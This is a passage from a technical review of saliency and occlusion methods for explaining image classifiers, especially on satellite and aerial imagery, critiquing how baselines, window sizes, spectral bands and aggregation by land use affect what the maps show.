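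Small windows are less sensitive to evidence spread over a large area. If the evidence for "forest" covers half a tile, hiding 0.7 per cent of the tile leaves nearly all of that evidence visible, and the output may hardly change. A large window is more likely to hide enough evidence to change the output, but the map then can't show which part of the window mattered. A narrow road and a forest in the same tile may well need different window sizes, so it makes sense to compute maps at two or three.

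### What a fall in the output measures

Before averaging, each value in an occlusion map directly measures how one edit changes the model's output. Grad-CAM can highlight regions that have no effect on the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a VGG-16 network in which the bottom strip of the image could not affect the output, yet Grad-CAM still highlighted areas there. An occlusion window entirely inside that strip would record a drop of exactly zero.

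But the measurement is only of the effect of covering one region on its own with one baseline value. That effect can differ a great deal from how much the model relies on the region, which is what readers usually want to know.

Occlusion sensitivity can miss redundant cues. Suppose a harbour tile shows two identical ships, each of which supports a score of 4 for "ship", and the model's score is the larger of the two. Covering either ship alone leaves the score at 4, so both ships get zero on the map, even though covering both would lower the score to 0.

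The opposite happens when the score depends on two cues appearing together. For example, a model might recognise a bridge only when both a road and water are visible. Covering either one then removes the whole score, so the map attributes the full score to each. The table compares these two cases with a model that adds the contributions of its cues.

| How the model combines two cues | Score with both | Score with one | Score with neither | Fall when one is covered |
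|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two (4 and 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two (2 and 2) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Smaller of the two (4 and 4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All three models give the original image the same score, but the value at each cue on their occlusion maps is 0 for the first model, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. The values on the map add up to the score only for the model that sums the cues.

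*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) places occlusion within a larger family of methods. A region's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, averages the effect of adding that region to every possible set of the other regions. Removing one region from an otherwise complete image gives a single term of that average. In the harbour tile, the first ship to appear adds 4 and the second adds nothing, so each ship's Shapley value is (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

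The Shapley value therefore captures the ships' influence. It is also 2 for each cue in the other two models, so it can't be used to distinguish the three models. Twenty regions have more than a million possible combinations, so researchers have to estimate the value from a sample. A more limited check is to cover regions in pairs. The 64 windows form 2,016 pairs, but a researcher who suspects that two ships are redundant needs to cover only that pair.

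A map of probabilities can also hide a real effect, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high scores. For the model's most confident predictions, the map can be almost blank, and rescaling it for display then magnifies tiny differences.

Recording the class score instead avoids this problem. Using the logarithm of the probability, as Blücher and colleagues do for Shapley values, does not help much, because the logarithm is almost linear for probabilities near 1.

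### When covering adds evidence

An image with a black square in it is usually out of distribution, since few training images contain anything similar. For example, Klotz and colleagues blacked out part of the farmland in a DeepGlobe tile, and the model's output for agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the tile black, the output was still 0.38.

The formula gives that window a value of −0.09, which would count the field as evidence against farmland. If the output comes from a sigmoid, the effect is larger than it looks, because the underlying class score more than doubled, from 2.2 to 4.6. Klotz and colleagues attribute the result to the black baseline. Some farmland remained visible, as is common when one class fills much of a tile, and this could explain why the output did not fall, but not why it rose. One tile doesn't show how often such a rise happens.

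Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* that painting pixels black can add information as well as remove it, because black is itself a colour. If a model distinguishes black cats from white cats, blacking out part of a black cat may strengthen the evidence for "black cat". In an aerial image, a black rectangle might resemble deep water or shadow.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out more and more squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, presumably because the black squares looked like a grid. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original content. They changed quickly even when the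 least salient squares were blacked out first.

A single occlusion window alters the image less than dozens of scattered squares do, and Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches, so the crossword effect is probably weaker for one 50 by 50 window. But the farmland example shows that one block can still mislead.

They also tested a task closer to land-cover labelling, in which a model lists all the objects in a photograph. They blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs, except where a person overlapped another labelled object, and compared the lists of other objects before and after. The ResNet-50's lists changed more often than those of a vision transformer that had the same regions removed from its input. An occlusion map for one class can therefore include side effects of covering an object of another class.

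For the vision transformer, Jain and colleagues removed patches by deleting their tokens instead of painting over them, and left the other tokens with their original position information. The transformer often kept its original prediction with large parts of the image gone, and its wrong answers tended to be related to the original class. This is probably the cleanest form of removal, but it doesn't work for a convolutional network, which needs a complete grid of pixels. Training a ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out also reduced the bias, but the resulting map then explains the retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original.

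### Choosing the baseline value

A baseline of zero is ambiguous because many pipelines subtract the average colour of the training images before the input reaches the network. A zero inserted before this step is black, while a zero inserted after it is the average colour. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) treats the two as separate baselines. In satellite images, zero may also be physically unrealistic in some spectral bands.

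The dataset's average colour is less extreme than black, but it isn't neutral either. Jain and colleagues found much the same bias in the ResNet when they replaced black with this average, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel.

*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways to colour covered segments and found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid the least information from the model. The gap between this method and the others widened when the segments were smaller, because a small segment is already close to a single colour. A field of even green crops would look almost the same after being covered this way.

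Blurring has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Jain and colleagues found less bias with a blur than with a fixed colour, but they could still roughly recognise images that they had blurred completely. They used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, cut off at 10 pixels from the centre, which makes it weaker than a full Gaussian blur with the same standard deviation. Brunke and colleagues found that standard deviations of 3 or 5, which earlier papers had used, can leave the probability of the original class far above zero, while at 10 it was about zero. A weak blur therefore tests whether the model needs the region's fine texture rather than the region as a whole.

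Inpainting fills the gap with new content that fits the surroundings. Simple methods extend the nearby colours inward, while newer ones generate realistic content with a diffusion model. The result looks more natural, but Zhu and colleagues warn that it may put evidence for the class back in. If the gap is in the middle of a wheat field, the most realistic filling is more wheat, so the output won't fall however much the model relies on wheat. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) limits inpainting to half the image, because beyond that the diffusion model often just adds another object.

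Blücher and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They removed regions from images in random order until none were left, and averaged the probability of the original class over the whole process. They then varied one choice at a time and took the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the results. What replaced the removed regions mattered most, with a spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for whether the regions were squares or followed the outlines of objects.

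They treat a high remaining probability as a sign that the covered images are reliable inputs. That seems only partly right, since a fill that restores the covered object would also score well. The result also depends on how the model was trained. A standard ResNet-50 soon lost the correct class when they filled regions with the mean colour, but another ResNet-50, trained with heavily altered images, still predicted the class confidently with much of the picture gone. A baseline that suits one network may therefore be a poor choice for another with the same architecture.

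*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* gives a similar comparison for a transformer that sorts breast scans into three classes. It removed patches in random order and averaged the model's confidence over the whole process:

| Replacement | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Very dark value, outside the normal range | 0.355 |
| Very bright value, outside the normal range | 0.409 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 |
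| Patches excluded from the attention calculation | 0.512 |

Each run removed the same patches in the same kind of random order, so the differences come from the replacement value. With the very dark value, the average was close to one third, which is what uniform guessing among three classes would give. A large drop in an occlusion map may likewise come partly from the covering itself.

No study here found a replacement that is safe in general. Black and other fixed colours hide the content but may add misleading evidence, while blurs and inpainting look more natural but may leave some of the original evidence in place. For a convolutional network, a sensible precaution is to compute maps with at least two different kinds of replacement and to distrust any region that is bright in only one of them. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* instead proposes adjusting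 the map with a score for how closely each covered image resembles normal data, so the result depends on the quality of that score.

### LIME and RISE

Two related methods cover many regions at once, which lets them pick up redundant cues that a single window misses.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into segments of similar colour and makes copies with random combinations of segments hidden. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which segments are visible, usually counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each segment's weight in the linear model becomes its value on the map. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image, and Klotz and colleagues divided each image into 15 segments. In the harbour example, if each ship is visible in a random half of the copies and all copies count equally, LIME gives each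 ship a weight of 2, whereas occlusion gave each ship 0.

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) uses random masks instead of segments. It draws a coarse grid, typically 7 by 7, makes each cell visible with probability p, and enlarges the grid to a smooth mask with a random shift. With N masks, the value of a pixel is

S(i, j) = (1/(pN)) Σₘ f(x masked by m) × m(i, j)

This is roughly the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. In the harbour example, if p = 0.5 and the masks show or hide each ship independently, a pixel on either ship gets 4. A pixel on empty water gets 3, because at least one ship is visible in three quarters of the masks. Only differences within a RISE map are informative, and here the difference between ship and water is small.

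Both methods still need a baseline value. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for a ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the top-ranked regions for different colours agreed hardly more than random selections would. Brunke and colleagues changed the baseline in RISE and got maps that highlighted a bird's left wing in one case and its feet in another.

Random masks add a further source of error. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 32,768 masks per run, about four times the usual number. The three maps nearly agreed for only 389 photographs. They disagreed for a picture of several goldfish, where almost any mask that shows half the image leaves at least one fish visible, so the output barely changes. The maps agreed when the masks showed only a tenth of the image.

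Brunke and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the current methods of this kind in practice. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one ResNet-50 and an agreement threshold they chose themselves. Their check is still worth copying. They run RISE again with new masks and see whether the map changes. Plain occlusion has no random masks and gives the same map every time, so the equivalent check is to change the window size or the baseline value.

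## Why overhead images strain both methods

A photograph of a dog usually contains one head, and covering the head can change the prediction. An aerial tile of forest has much the same texture throughout, so the model can still recognise it when any one part is covered. Overhead images also tend to be small, repeat the same object and have more than three spectral bands. Each of these properties affects occlusion sensitivity and Grad-CAM differently.

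### Classes that fill the tile

An occlusion window can miss evidence spread over an area larger than the window. Klotz and colleagues argue that this matters less in ordinary photographs, because the distinguishing features, such as a silhouette, often occur only once.

Suppose a score of 4 for "forest" comes equally from every pixel of a 120 by 120 tile, and covered pixels add nothing. Covering a 50 by 50 window removes 17 per cent of the score, lowering it to 3.3 and the sigmoid probability from 0.982 to 0.965. Now suppose a score of 4 for "water" comes entirely from a pond that fits under the window. Covering the pond lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5, a drop about 28 times as large, even though the model depends just as completely on the trees for "forest" as on the pond for "water". Rescaling each map to the same peak brightness hides this difference in the size of the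 drops.

LIME has a similar problem. The model still classifies most of LIME's altered copies of a forest tile as forest, so the linear fit has little variation to work with. According to Klotz and colleagues, LIME then gives nearly equal weight to every segment. The copies with most of the forest hidden would be the informative ones, but LIME usually counts them least because they are furthest from the original.

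Grad-CAM doesn't cover any of the image, so it avoids this problem, but it spreads the evidence for a large class thinly. A ResNet's class score is the mean of its class activation map, so on a map of 4 by 4 cells, a score of 4 can come from sixteen cells with a value of 4 each, or from two cells with a value of 32 each and the rest at zero. Klotz and colleagues saw the same effect with layer-wise relevance propagation, which also divides up a fixed total. On a tile with similar scores for farmland and urban land, pixel values reached 0.02 for the farmland, which covered more ground, and 0.18 for the urban land.

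When evidence is spread thinly across an image, the map's colours are hard to interpret. Suppose the sixteen cells of a forest map range from 3.6 to 4.4. Dividing by the highest value gives a nearly even map, from 0.82 to 1. Many programs subtract the lowest value first, which turns the weakest cell dark and the strongest one bright. The map then shows scattered bright patches, although every cell contributed about the same. A reader can't distinguish it from the map of a model that used only a few clumps of trees.

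For one DeepGlobe tile covered almost entirely by forest, Klotz and colleagues show an occlusion map that is bright over all the trees and a relevance propagation map concentrated in one small area. On a standard measure of sparseness, which is higher for more compact maps, the occlusion map scored 0.08 and the other 0.47. Klotz and colleagues call the compact map misleading. They may be right, but the outline of the forest isn't enough to confirm it, because a model could label the tile from a small part of the canopy. Overlap scores don't help either, because when the class fills the whole tile, every bright pixel falls inside the outline and even a random map gets a perfect score.

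### What one cell covers on the ground

A standard ResNet halves the width of its grid five times, rounding up where necessary. A tile 120 pixels wide therefore shrinks to 60, 30, 15, 8 and finally 4 cells across. The table shows the effect on the three datasets that Klotz and colleagues used. The third, Five Billion Pixels, has four-band images of China from the Gaofen-2 satellite.

| Dataset | Pixel size | Tile width | Grad-CAM grid | Width of one cell | Width of a 50-pixel window |
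|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 10 m | 1,200 m | 4 × 4 | 300 m | 500 m |
| Five Billion Pixels | 4 m | 1,024 m | 8 × 8 | 128 m | 200 m |
| DeepGlobe | 0.5 m | 60 m | 4 × 4 | 15 m | 25 m |

For both DeepGlobe and BigEarthNet tiles, the heatmap's 14,400 pixels are interpolated from 16 values, one per cell. A cell covers an area about the size of a house on a DeepGlobe tile, but on a BigEarthNet tile it can hold several fields, a stream and a road.

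Even those 16 numbers match their positions only roughly. In ResNet-50, each cell of the last block can be influenced by an area several hundred pixels wide, which is larger than the whole tile. Pixels near the cell's position usually have the most influence, but a bright corner of the map may be partly due to something in the middle of the tile.

Researchers can enlarge the tile before passing it to the network. At 224 by 224 pixels, the grid becomes 7 by 7, and each cell covers about 170 metres of a BigEarthNet tile. Enlarging adds no detail, and it makes sense only if the model was trained on tiles enlarged the same way. Researchers can instead take the map from the second-to-last block, which gives an 8 by 8 grid of 150-metre cells, but the map is then no longer an exact breakdown of the class score.

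Occlusion has no fixed grid. A 10-pixel window would resolve 100 metres on the same tile, but small windows are the most likely to miss a class that covers a large area.

### Several objects of one class

*Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023), a survey, warns that Grad-CAM may not highlight every instance of an object that appears several times in an image. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM located only one, and they attribute the failure to the averaging of gradients.

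Their argument considers two objects that activate separate parts of the same feature map. Each covers N of the map's Z cells. The gradient is g₁ at every cell of the first object, g₂ at every cell of the second and zero elsewhere. The channel's weight is then

α = (N/Z) (g₁ + g₂)

When Grad-CAM sums the gradients from two objects, the larger gradient dominates, and the same weight applies to both objects. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the map loses the detail needed to separate them.

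Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients into a single weight, so two equally activated aeroplanes in that channel always have the same brightness. Averaging therefore doesn't explain why one would be missing from the channel's map while the other is visible. Suppose each aeroplane fills one of 16 cells with an activation of 4, and the gradients are 0.8 and 0.2 in those cells and zero elsewhere. The weight is 1/16, so both aeroplanes get 0.25 on the map. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gives 3.2 and 0.8. Averaging wrongly makes the weaker contributor look as important as the stronger one, but both aeroplanes are visible. If the gradients are 0.2 and −0.8 instead, the weight is negative and Grad-CAM's ReLU removes both aeroplanes, including the one that raises the score.

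If objects of the same class activate different channels, one whose channel is active in fewer cells could fade in the Grad-CAM map. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ to prevent this, but in their example they assume a gradient of 1 wherever a channel is active and 0 elsewhere.

Neither explanation applies at the output of a ResNet's last block. Each channel has the same gradient at every position there, so two objects can't have different gradients and the number of active cells doesn't affect the weight. Some software instead takes the map from the last convolution inside the block, before the final ReLU, where the gradient is zero wherever that ReLU outputs zero and one constant elsewhere. Small areas then get small weights again, though two active aeroplanes in the same channel still have equal gradients. Klotz and colleagues used ResNets and "the last convolutional layer",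 so their maps depend on exactly where in the block they were taken.

The source they cite for the five aeroplanes, *Better Visual Interpretation for Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2022), points to another cause. Huang, Sun and colleagues studied class activation mapping, which doesn't average gradients. They attribute the missing objects to the features, because a network trained only to classify need not retain information about every object. One clear aeroplane may be enough to label a scene "airport". They add a second task, in which the network must rebuild the input image pixel by pixel from its features, and report better classification and more accurate location of the objects.

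This explanation fits the evidence better. If the original network used only one aeroplane, a map with one bright aeroplane was faithful. The repaired map may show all five, but it explains a different network.

Occlusion can help show which case applies, but not with the usual single window. Covering one aeroplane leaves four, so the score may barely change, as with the two identical ships in the harbour example. A researcher can instead cover four aeroplanes and leave one, repeating this for each of the five. If the score stays high whichever aeroplane remains, the model can use any of them, and the single bright spot wrongly suggests that it depends on one in particular.

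Grad-CAM++ is a common choice for scenes with several objects, but the weights it adds to Grad-CAM have little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, examined these weights, which the method calculates separately for each cell. For a sample image in VGG-16, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and the values for 10,000 photographs also clustered around one half. A few were very unstable, with extremes of about −1.4 million and 560,000. Because the weights are nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ is effectively Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero.

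In a ResNet, this leaves out every channel that counts against the class. If one channel adds 3 to a cell and another subtracts 5, Grad-CAM shows the cell as dark, while Grad-CAM++ shows it as bright. Grad-CAM++ may well reveal more aeroplanes, but it may also highlight places where the evidence against "aeroplane" outweighed the evidence for it.

The question largely doesn't arise for object detectors, because each predicted box has its own class score. In the aerial wildlife study *On Thin Ice*, each map starts from the score of one prediction, so it explains one detected animal.

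### Which band mattered

Grad-CAM gives a value for each location in the image but not for each spectral band, because the network's first layer mixes the bands. The 2,048 channels at the end of a ResNet-50 are learned features, not spectral bands such as red or near-infrared, although *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* describes the weights in class activation mapping as the importance of each spectral channel.

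Occlusion can cover one band across the whole image instead of all bands in one window. The result is a single number per band:

D(b) = f(x) − f(x with band b replaced)

Occlusion can also cover one band in one window at a time. For ten bands and 64 window positions, this takes 640 altered images and gives a separate map for each band.

The baseline value is harder to choose than in a colour photograph. Klotz and colleagues note that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image, and that some near-infrared radiation is always present. In a thermal band measured in kelvins, a value of zero would mean the ground was at absolute zero. Leaves reflect far more near-infrared than red light, while water absorbs nearly all near-infrared. Setting a forest's near-infrared band to zero therefore makes it resemble water in that band, and the model may respond to that resemblance as well as to the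 missing information.

The band's mean is a more realistic replacement value. Chowdhury, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (*From Bands to Depth*, 2026) used it to test a network that estimates shallow-water depth from three Sentinel-2 bands. Replacing the green band raised the error by 0.82 metres, blue by 0.53 and red by 0.22. This order makes physical sense because water absorbs red light quickly. They measured the rise in error instead of the change in output, so a band that shifts many predictions without making them worse on average would look unimportant. They also warn that correlated bands can mask each other's effect.

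*SatMAE* (2022), which introduced a transformer for satellite images, replaced groups of bands with their means in a model trained on all 13 Sentinel-2 bands. Replacing the three visible bands reduced accuracy from 57.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent, and replacing three bands at the edge of the visible range reduced it to 13.3 per cent. Even replacing B1, a band the researchers left out of their other experiments, lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. These results are hard to interpret mainly because the bands are correlated.

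Training without the bands can give a very different impression of how much they matter. *Ben-ge* (2023) trained separate classifiers on an extended version of BigEarthNet. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 79.5 per cent with twelve bands, 77.1 with four and 75.6 with only the visible three, so dropping nine bands before training lowered it by about four points. The tasks and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a trained model can depend heavily on bands that a new model could do without. *SatMAE* notes that retraining without each band would be the proper way to measure its usefulness, but rejects this as too computationally demanding.

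In *Illusion of Explainability*, Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) retrained their model, which assigns a crop to each pixel in a series of Sentinel-2 images of France. They ranked its ten bands by occlusion, setting one band to zero on every date, and by Shapley values, which average a band's effect over many combinations of the others. Bands in the red edge, near-infrared and short-wave infrared ranked high by both methods, as botanists and remote sensing specialists would expect.

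They first removed the bands one at a time in ranked order, without retraining. The table gives the area under the class-probability curve, so lower values mean the probability fell faster.

| Replacement | Occlusion ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.079 | 0.245 |
| The band's mean | 0.226 | 0.343 |
| The same band from another place | 0.242 | 0.324 |

The occlusion ranking beat random order with every replacement value. Its lead was largest with zeros, which were also used to produce the ranking, so part of that lead probably comes from the classifier's reaction to zeros in both the ranking and the test.

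The rankings did not predict which bands would train a good new model. Tahiliani and colleagues tested this with the Shapley ranking, whose order for each crop agreed fairly well with occlusion (average rank correlation of 0.78). New models trained on the five lowest-ranked bands did as well as or better than those trained on the five highest. The researchers had also trained the original model a second time with the same code and random seed, and it was equally accurate. Its ranking differed by a single swap of bands, but this time the models trained on the top five did better.

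Redundancy is a plausible reason. Tahiliani and colleagues calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent signals a set of bands contains:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the bands' correlation matrix. The ratio ranges from 1, when the five bands are perfectly correlated, to 5, when they are uncorrelated. All 252 possible sets of five bands had ratios between 1.35 and 2.62, so many different sets carry much the same information.

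An occlusion ranking of bands can correctly describe one trained model and still be a poor guide to which bands a future satellite should carry.

Grad-CAM's single map also doesn't show which dates influenced the classification. *Exploring Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Forest Classification* (2026) used integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input and gives a value for every band on every date. For beech, the values peaked around day 120 of the year in the green, red-edge and short-wave infrared bands. For Scots pine, a short-wave infrared band stood out between about days 130 and 190. These results are useful for forming hypotheses about leaf growth, but they also depend on the baseline and are affected by the same correlations between bands.

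### Covering a whole sensor

Some models combine data from several sensors, and occlusion can remove one sensor's data at a time. *Deep Occlusion Framework for Multimodal Earth Observation Data* (Ekim and Schmitt, 2024) does this for a network that rates how natural the land is at each pixel, from 0 to 100. The network's 14 input channels are ten Sentinel-2 bands, two Sentinel-1 radar channels, a land-cover map and the brightness of lights at night.

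They set one source to zero and measured how much this changed the network's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent the image. Averaged over the test set, Sentinel-2 had the largest effect, followed by Sentinel-1, and the other two had relatively weak effects. But the night lights dominated in one residential area, so a ranking for the whole dataset can be wrong for a particular place.

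The overall ranking calls for caution, partly because Sentinel-2 supplies ten of the 14 channels, so removing it changes far more of the input than removing any other source. Zero also means different things for different sources. Ekim and Schmitt divided the Sentinel-2 values by 10,000, so zero means no reflected light, but they standardised the others by their mean and standard deviation, so zero means an average value. For the land-cover map, that is the average of the class codes, which isn't a land-cover type. An embedding can also change a lot in a direction that hardly affects the prediction.

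Ekim and Schmitt repeated the test with ones, random noise and Gaussian noise in place of zeros, and reported a consistent order of influence among the data sources. But they describe Sentinel-1 as among both the most and the least influential, so the order is unclear.

They also ran the task with each source alone and compared its error with that of the full model. The size of this difference matched the embedding distances well. However, they used the absolute difference, which doesn't show whether a single source did better or worse than all four together. Sentinel-1 alone gave the best predictions, while leaving out Sentinel-2 worsened them most. The results support the claim that the two Sentinel sources matter most, but don't firmly establish which of the two matters more.

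### Grad-CAM versions designed for remote sensing

Song, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Bi-gradient verification for grad-CAM*, found that Grad-CAM marked contradictory regions in some remote sensing images. They argued that positive and negative gradients can both help distinguish classes. Their method hides feature maps inside the network and uses the fall in confidence to decide which gradient direction to trust for each class. They tested it on a remote sensing dataset and on general photographs, and report that it corrected the maps.

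The group's next version, *Median-Pooling Grad-CAM* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2021), made the simpler change of taking the median of each channel's gradients instead of the mean, so a few extreme cells can't dominate the weight. They compared it with other methods on several datasets and networks, partly with a new measure based on the drop in confidence. Using the median can change the map in a network like VGG-16. But at the output of a ResNet's last block, all the gradients in a channel are equal, so the median equals the mean and the map is the same as Grad-CAM's.

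Prob-POS, another method for remote sensing, addresses resolution and extent by choosing a layer for each class. It trains a small extra classifier, called a probe, on a layer's feature maps and uses the probe's weights to combine them into a single map. To compare layers, it starts from a fully covered image and restores the pixels in 32 steps, beginning with those brightest in the layer's map. It then picks the layer whose map recovers the class probability fastest.

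Prob-POS was tested with VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-50 on two collections of aerial scenes. The last layer generally worked best for classes with large, distinct objects, such as aeroplanes and tennis courts. Middle layers tended to work best for car parks and mobile home parks, and earlier layers worked best for farmland and forest. Prob-POS also beat Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on two measures of how the model's confidence changes when only the highlighted parts remain.

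That comparison favours Prob-POS somewhat, because it had already used a similar covering test to choose its layers. A deeper problem is that the probe's weights show which features in a layer can be used to recognise a class, but the original network may combine those features differently or ignore them. A detailed map of farmland texture from an early layer may therefore describe the probe well but not the classifier.

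More recent work has moved to new tasks, such as distinguishing similar types of object, like models of aircraft. *Hybrid-Gird*, by Zhu, You and colleagues, combines pixel-level maps with relations between local features for this task. Deleting the regions its method ranked highest lowered a classifier's accuracy by 16.9 per cent, more than deleting those Grad-CAM chose.

Chowdhury and colleagues adapted a relative of Grad-CAM to their water-depth model. Their method switches off one channel at a time in the network's last decoder block and weights the channel by the relative rise in depth error:

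wₖ = (E₋ₖ − E) / E

E is the error of the full model and E₋ₖ is the error without channel k. This weighting uses a measured effect instead of the gradient, but it requires the true depths. It also explains the model's accuracy more than its output. For example, a channel that strongly influences the prediction in the wrong direction gets a negative weight.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the maps on four tiles by keeping only the brightest pixels and filling the rest with a mean colour. With the brightest half kept, the error was 96 to 311 per cent higher than for the full image, and it rose further when they kept 30 or 20 per cent. They take this as evidence that the maps mark what the model relies on. The opposite conclusion is at least as plausible, because keeping the bright half should have preserved most of the accuracy if it held most of the evidence. The model also had to predict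 depths for the filled pixels, so the error would probably have risen with any map. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show whether the maps do better than chance.

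## What satellite and aerial studies conclude from the maps

A heatmap explains one output for one image. To say something general about cities or landscapes, researchers have to combine thousands of heatmaps, and how they combine them affects what they find.

### Adding up saliency by land use

One approach is to lay the heatmaps over a land-use map and measure how much saliency falls on each type of land use. *Socioeconomic correlations of urban patterns inferred from aerial images* (Levy Abitbol and Karsai, 2020) does this for Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Nice and Lille, using networks that predict income from aerial photographs.

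The French statistics office publishes average household income for squares of 200 by 200 metres. Levy Abitbol and Karsai matched each square to a photograph with 20-centimetre pixels and divided each city's squares into five income classes of equal size. They trained a separate EfficientNetB0, a compact convolutional network, for each city. On squares held out from training, the correlation between predicted and true classes ranged from 0.65 in Lyon to 0.71 in Nice, and 82 to 85 per cent of predictions were within one class of the true class.

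They then computed Guided Grad-CAM maps and overlaid the European Urban Atlas, which outlines areas such as railways, water and housing of various densities. After merging similar types and dropping rare ones, they had 19 land-use types. A large area collects more saliency simply because it is large, so they corrected for area:

r = (the land-use type's share of the tile's saliency) / (its share of the tile's area)

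If housing covers 40 per cent of a tile and has 60 per cent of the saliency, r is 60/40, or 1.5. A type is called over-activated when its average r is above 1.

They tested and rejected two hypotheses. The first (H0) was that all land-use types contribute equally to the prediction, which would make every ratio average 1. The second (H1) was that the ratio for one type doesn't depend on which other types are in the tile.

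Residential areas were over-activated in both low-income and high-income predictions, more strongly for high incomes in Lyon, Lille and Marseille, and for low incomes in Paris and Nice. Roads were generally active in all five cities. Railways and motorways stood out in Lyon and Marseille when the model predicted low incomes.

Levy Abitbol and Karsai conclude that the networks rely mostly on features inside residential areas and disregard correlations between income and other land use. In the income data, tiles with motorways, railways or industry were mostly poorer, and tiles with natural areas were more likely to be richer, so a model could have used these features as clues.

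That conclusion is weak, partly because the guided backpropagation used in these maps tends to highlight edges whatever the network has learned. Housing has many edges, such as roofs and garden fences, while water and fields are smooth, so the method may highlight housing more in any network. Levy Abitbol and Karsai knew of this criticism and responded by setting negative values to zero instead of taking absolute values, but this does not remove the edges. They also left out the highest and lowest 1 per cent of values, which limits the effect of outliers but may discard the pixels that mattered most. It would have been better to compare the ratios with those from an untrained network than with 1.

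The rejection of H1 has a simpler problem. In most cities, the ratio for dense housing rose by more than 20 per cent when the tile also contained water or natural areas, but this could happen even if the network responded to housing identically in every tile. Suppose it gives every housing pixel the same saliency and every water pixel none. In a tile of housing alone, housing has all the saliency and all the area, so its ratio is 1. In a tile that is half water, housing still has all the saliency but only half the area, so its ratio is 2. The same arithmetic predicts little change when housing of one density adjoins housing of another, which mostly matches the reported results. The H1 result may therefore largely repeat the H0 result.

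The way these networks produce their output raises another difficulty. Each network computes a single number p between 0 and 1, and the probability of every income class follows from it. For the second-poorest class, the formula is

P(class 2) = 5p(1 − p)⁴

The probability of class 2 peaks at p = 0.2, and class 2 is the most likely class when p is between 0.17 and 0.33. A Grad-CAM map for class 2 therefore shows signs of wealth in a tile with p = 0.18, where raising p makes class 2 more likely, and signs of poverty in a tile with p = 0.25, where lowering p does. Both tiles count as low-income in the totals, so if each map explains the predicted class, the low-income averages mix opposite kinds of evidence. Maps of p itself, with negative values kept, would have avoided this.

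Even a perfect overlay would show where the saliency falls but not what the network is using there, which in a housing area might be roof shapes, trees, parked cars or swimming pools. A low ratio for motorways does not prove that the networks ignore them, because a small patch of saliency can accompany a large effect on the output. Covering the motorways and checking whether the predicted income changes would test this directly. Levy Abitbol and Karsai advise caution because it is unclear how the choice of network and training settings affects the pattern.

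### Linking saliency to learned features

*Recognizing protected and anthropogenic patterns in landscapes* (Stomberg, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2023) maps how natural the land is in Norway, Sweden and Finland. It groups saliency by the network's own features rather than by land-use types that people have defined.

Naturalness has no agreed technical definition, so one study instead trained a network to classify whether an image comes from a strictly protected area or from a region of towns and farmland. The dataset has 23,919 Sentinel-2 images, each 2.56 kilometres across, of which 7,003 show protected land.

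The first part of the network, a U-Net, turns the ten spectral bands into a full-resolution activation map with three values per pixel. The second part, a small convolutional head, turns that map into a score from 0 (human-influenced) to 1 (protected). During training, Stomberg and colleagues pasted strips of one image onto another and set the target score by area, which made the model sensitive to small changes. The model misclassified 4 of 2,404 ordinary test tiles.

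Applying Grad-CAM and occlusion to the U-Net's activation map instead of the image avoids the coarse grid of a normal Grad-CAM map, but the result explains only the head. The U-Net has already mixed information from neighbouring pixels into the activation map, so a pixel may be bright because of its surroundings. Consistent with this, some roads come out too wide in the resulting maps, and groups of small forest clearings merge into one large area.

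The raw Grad-CAM maps had another flaw. Similar land could look intense in one tile and faint in the next, because the patterns in a tile affect one another's values. Stomberg and colleagues therefore harmonised the maps in four steps:

1. Treat the three activation values of each pixel in the training images as a point in a cube.
2. Divide the cube into 8,000 smaller cubes.
3. For each small cube, average the saliency of its pixels within each image, and then average over the images.
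4. For a new image, run the U-Net, find the small cube that each pixel falls into, and give the pixel that cube's average.

Pixels with activations that were rare in training stay grey.

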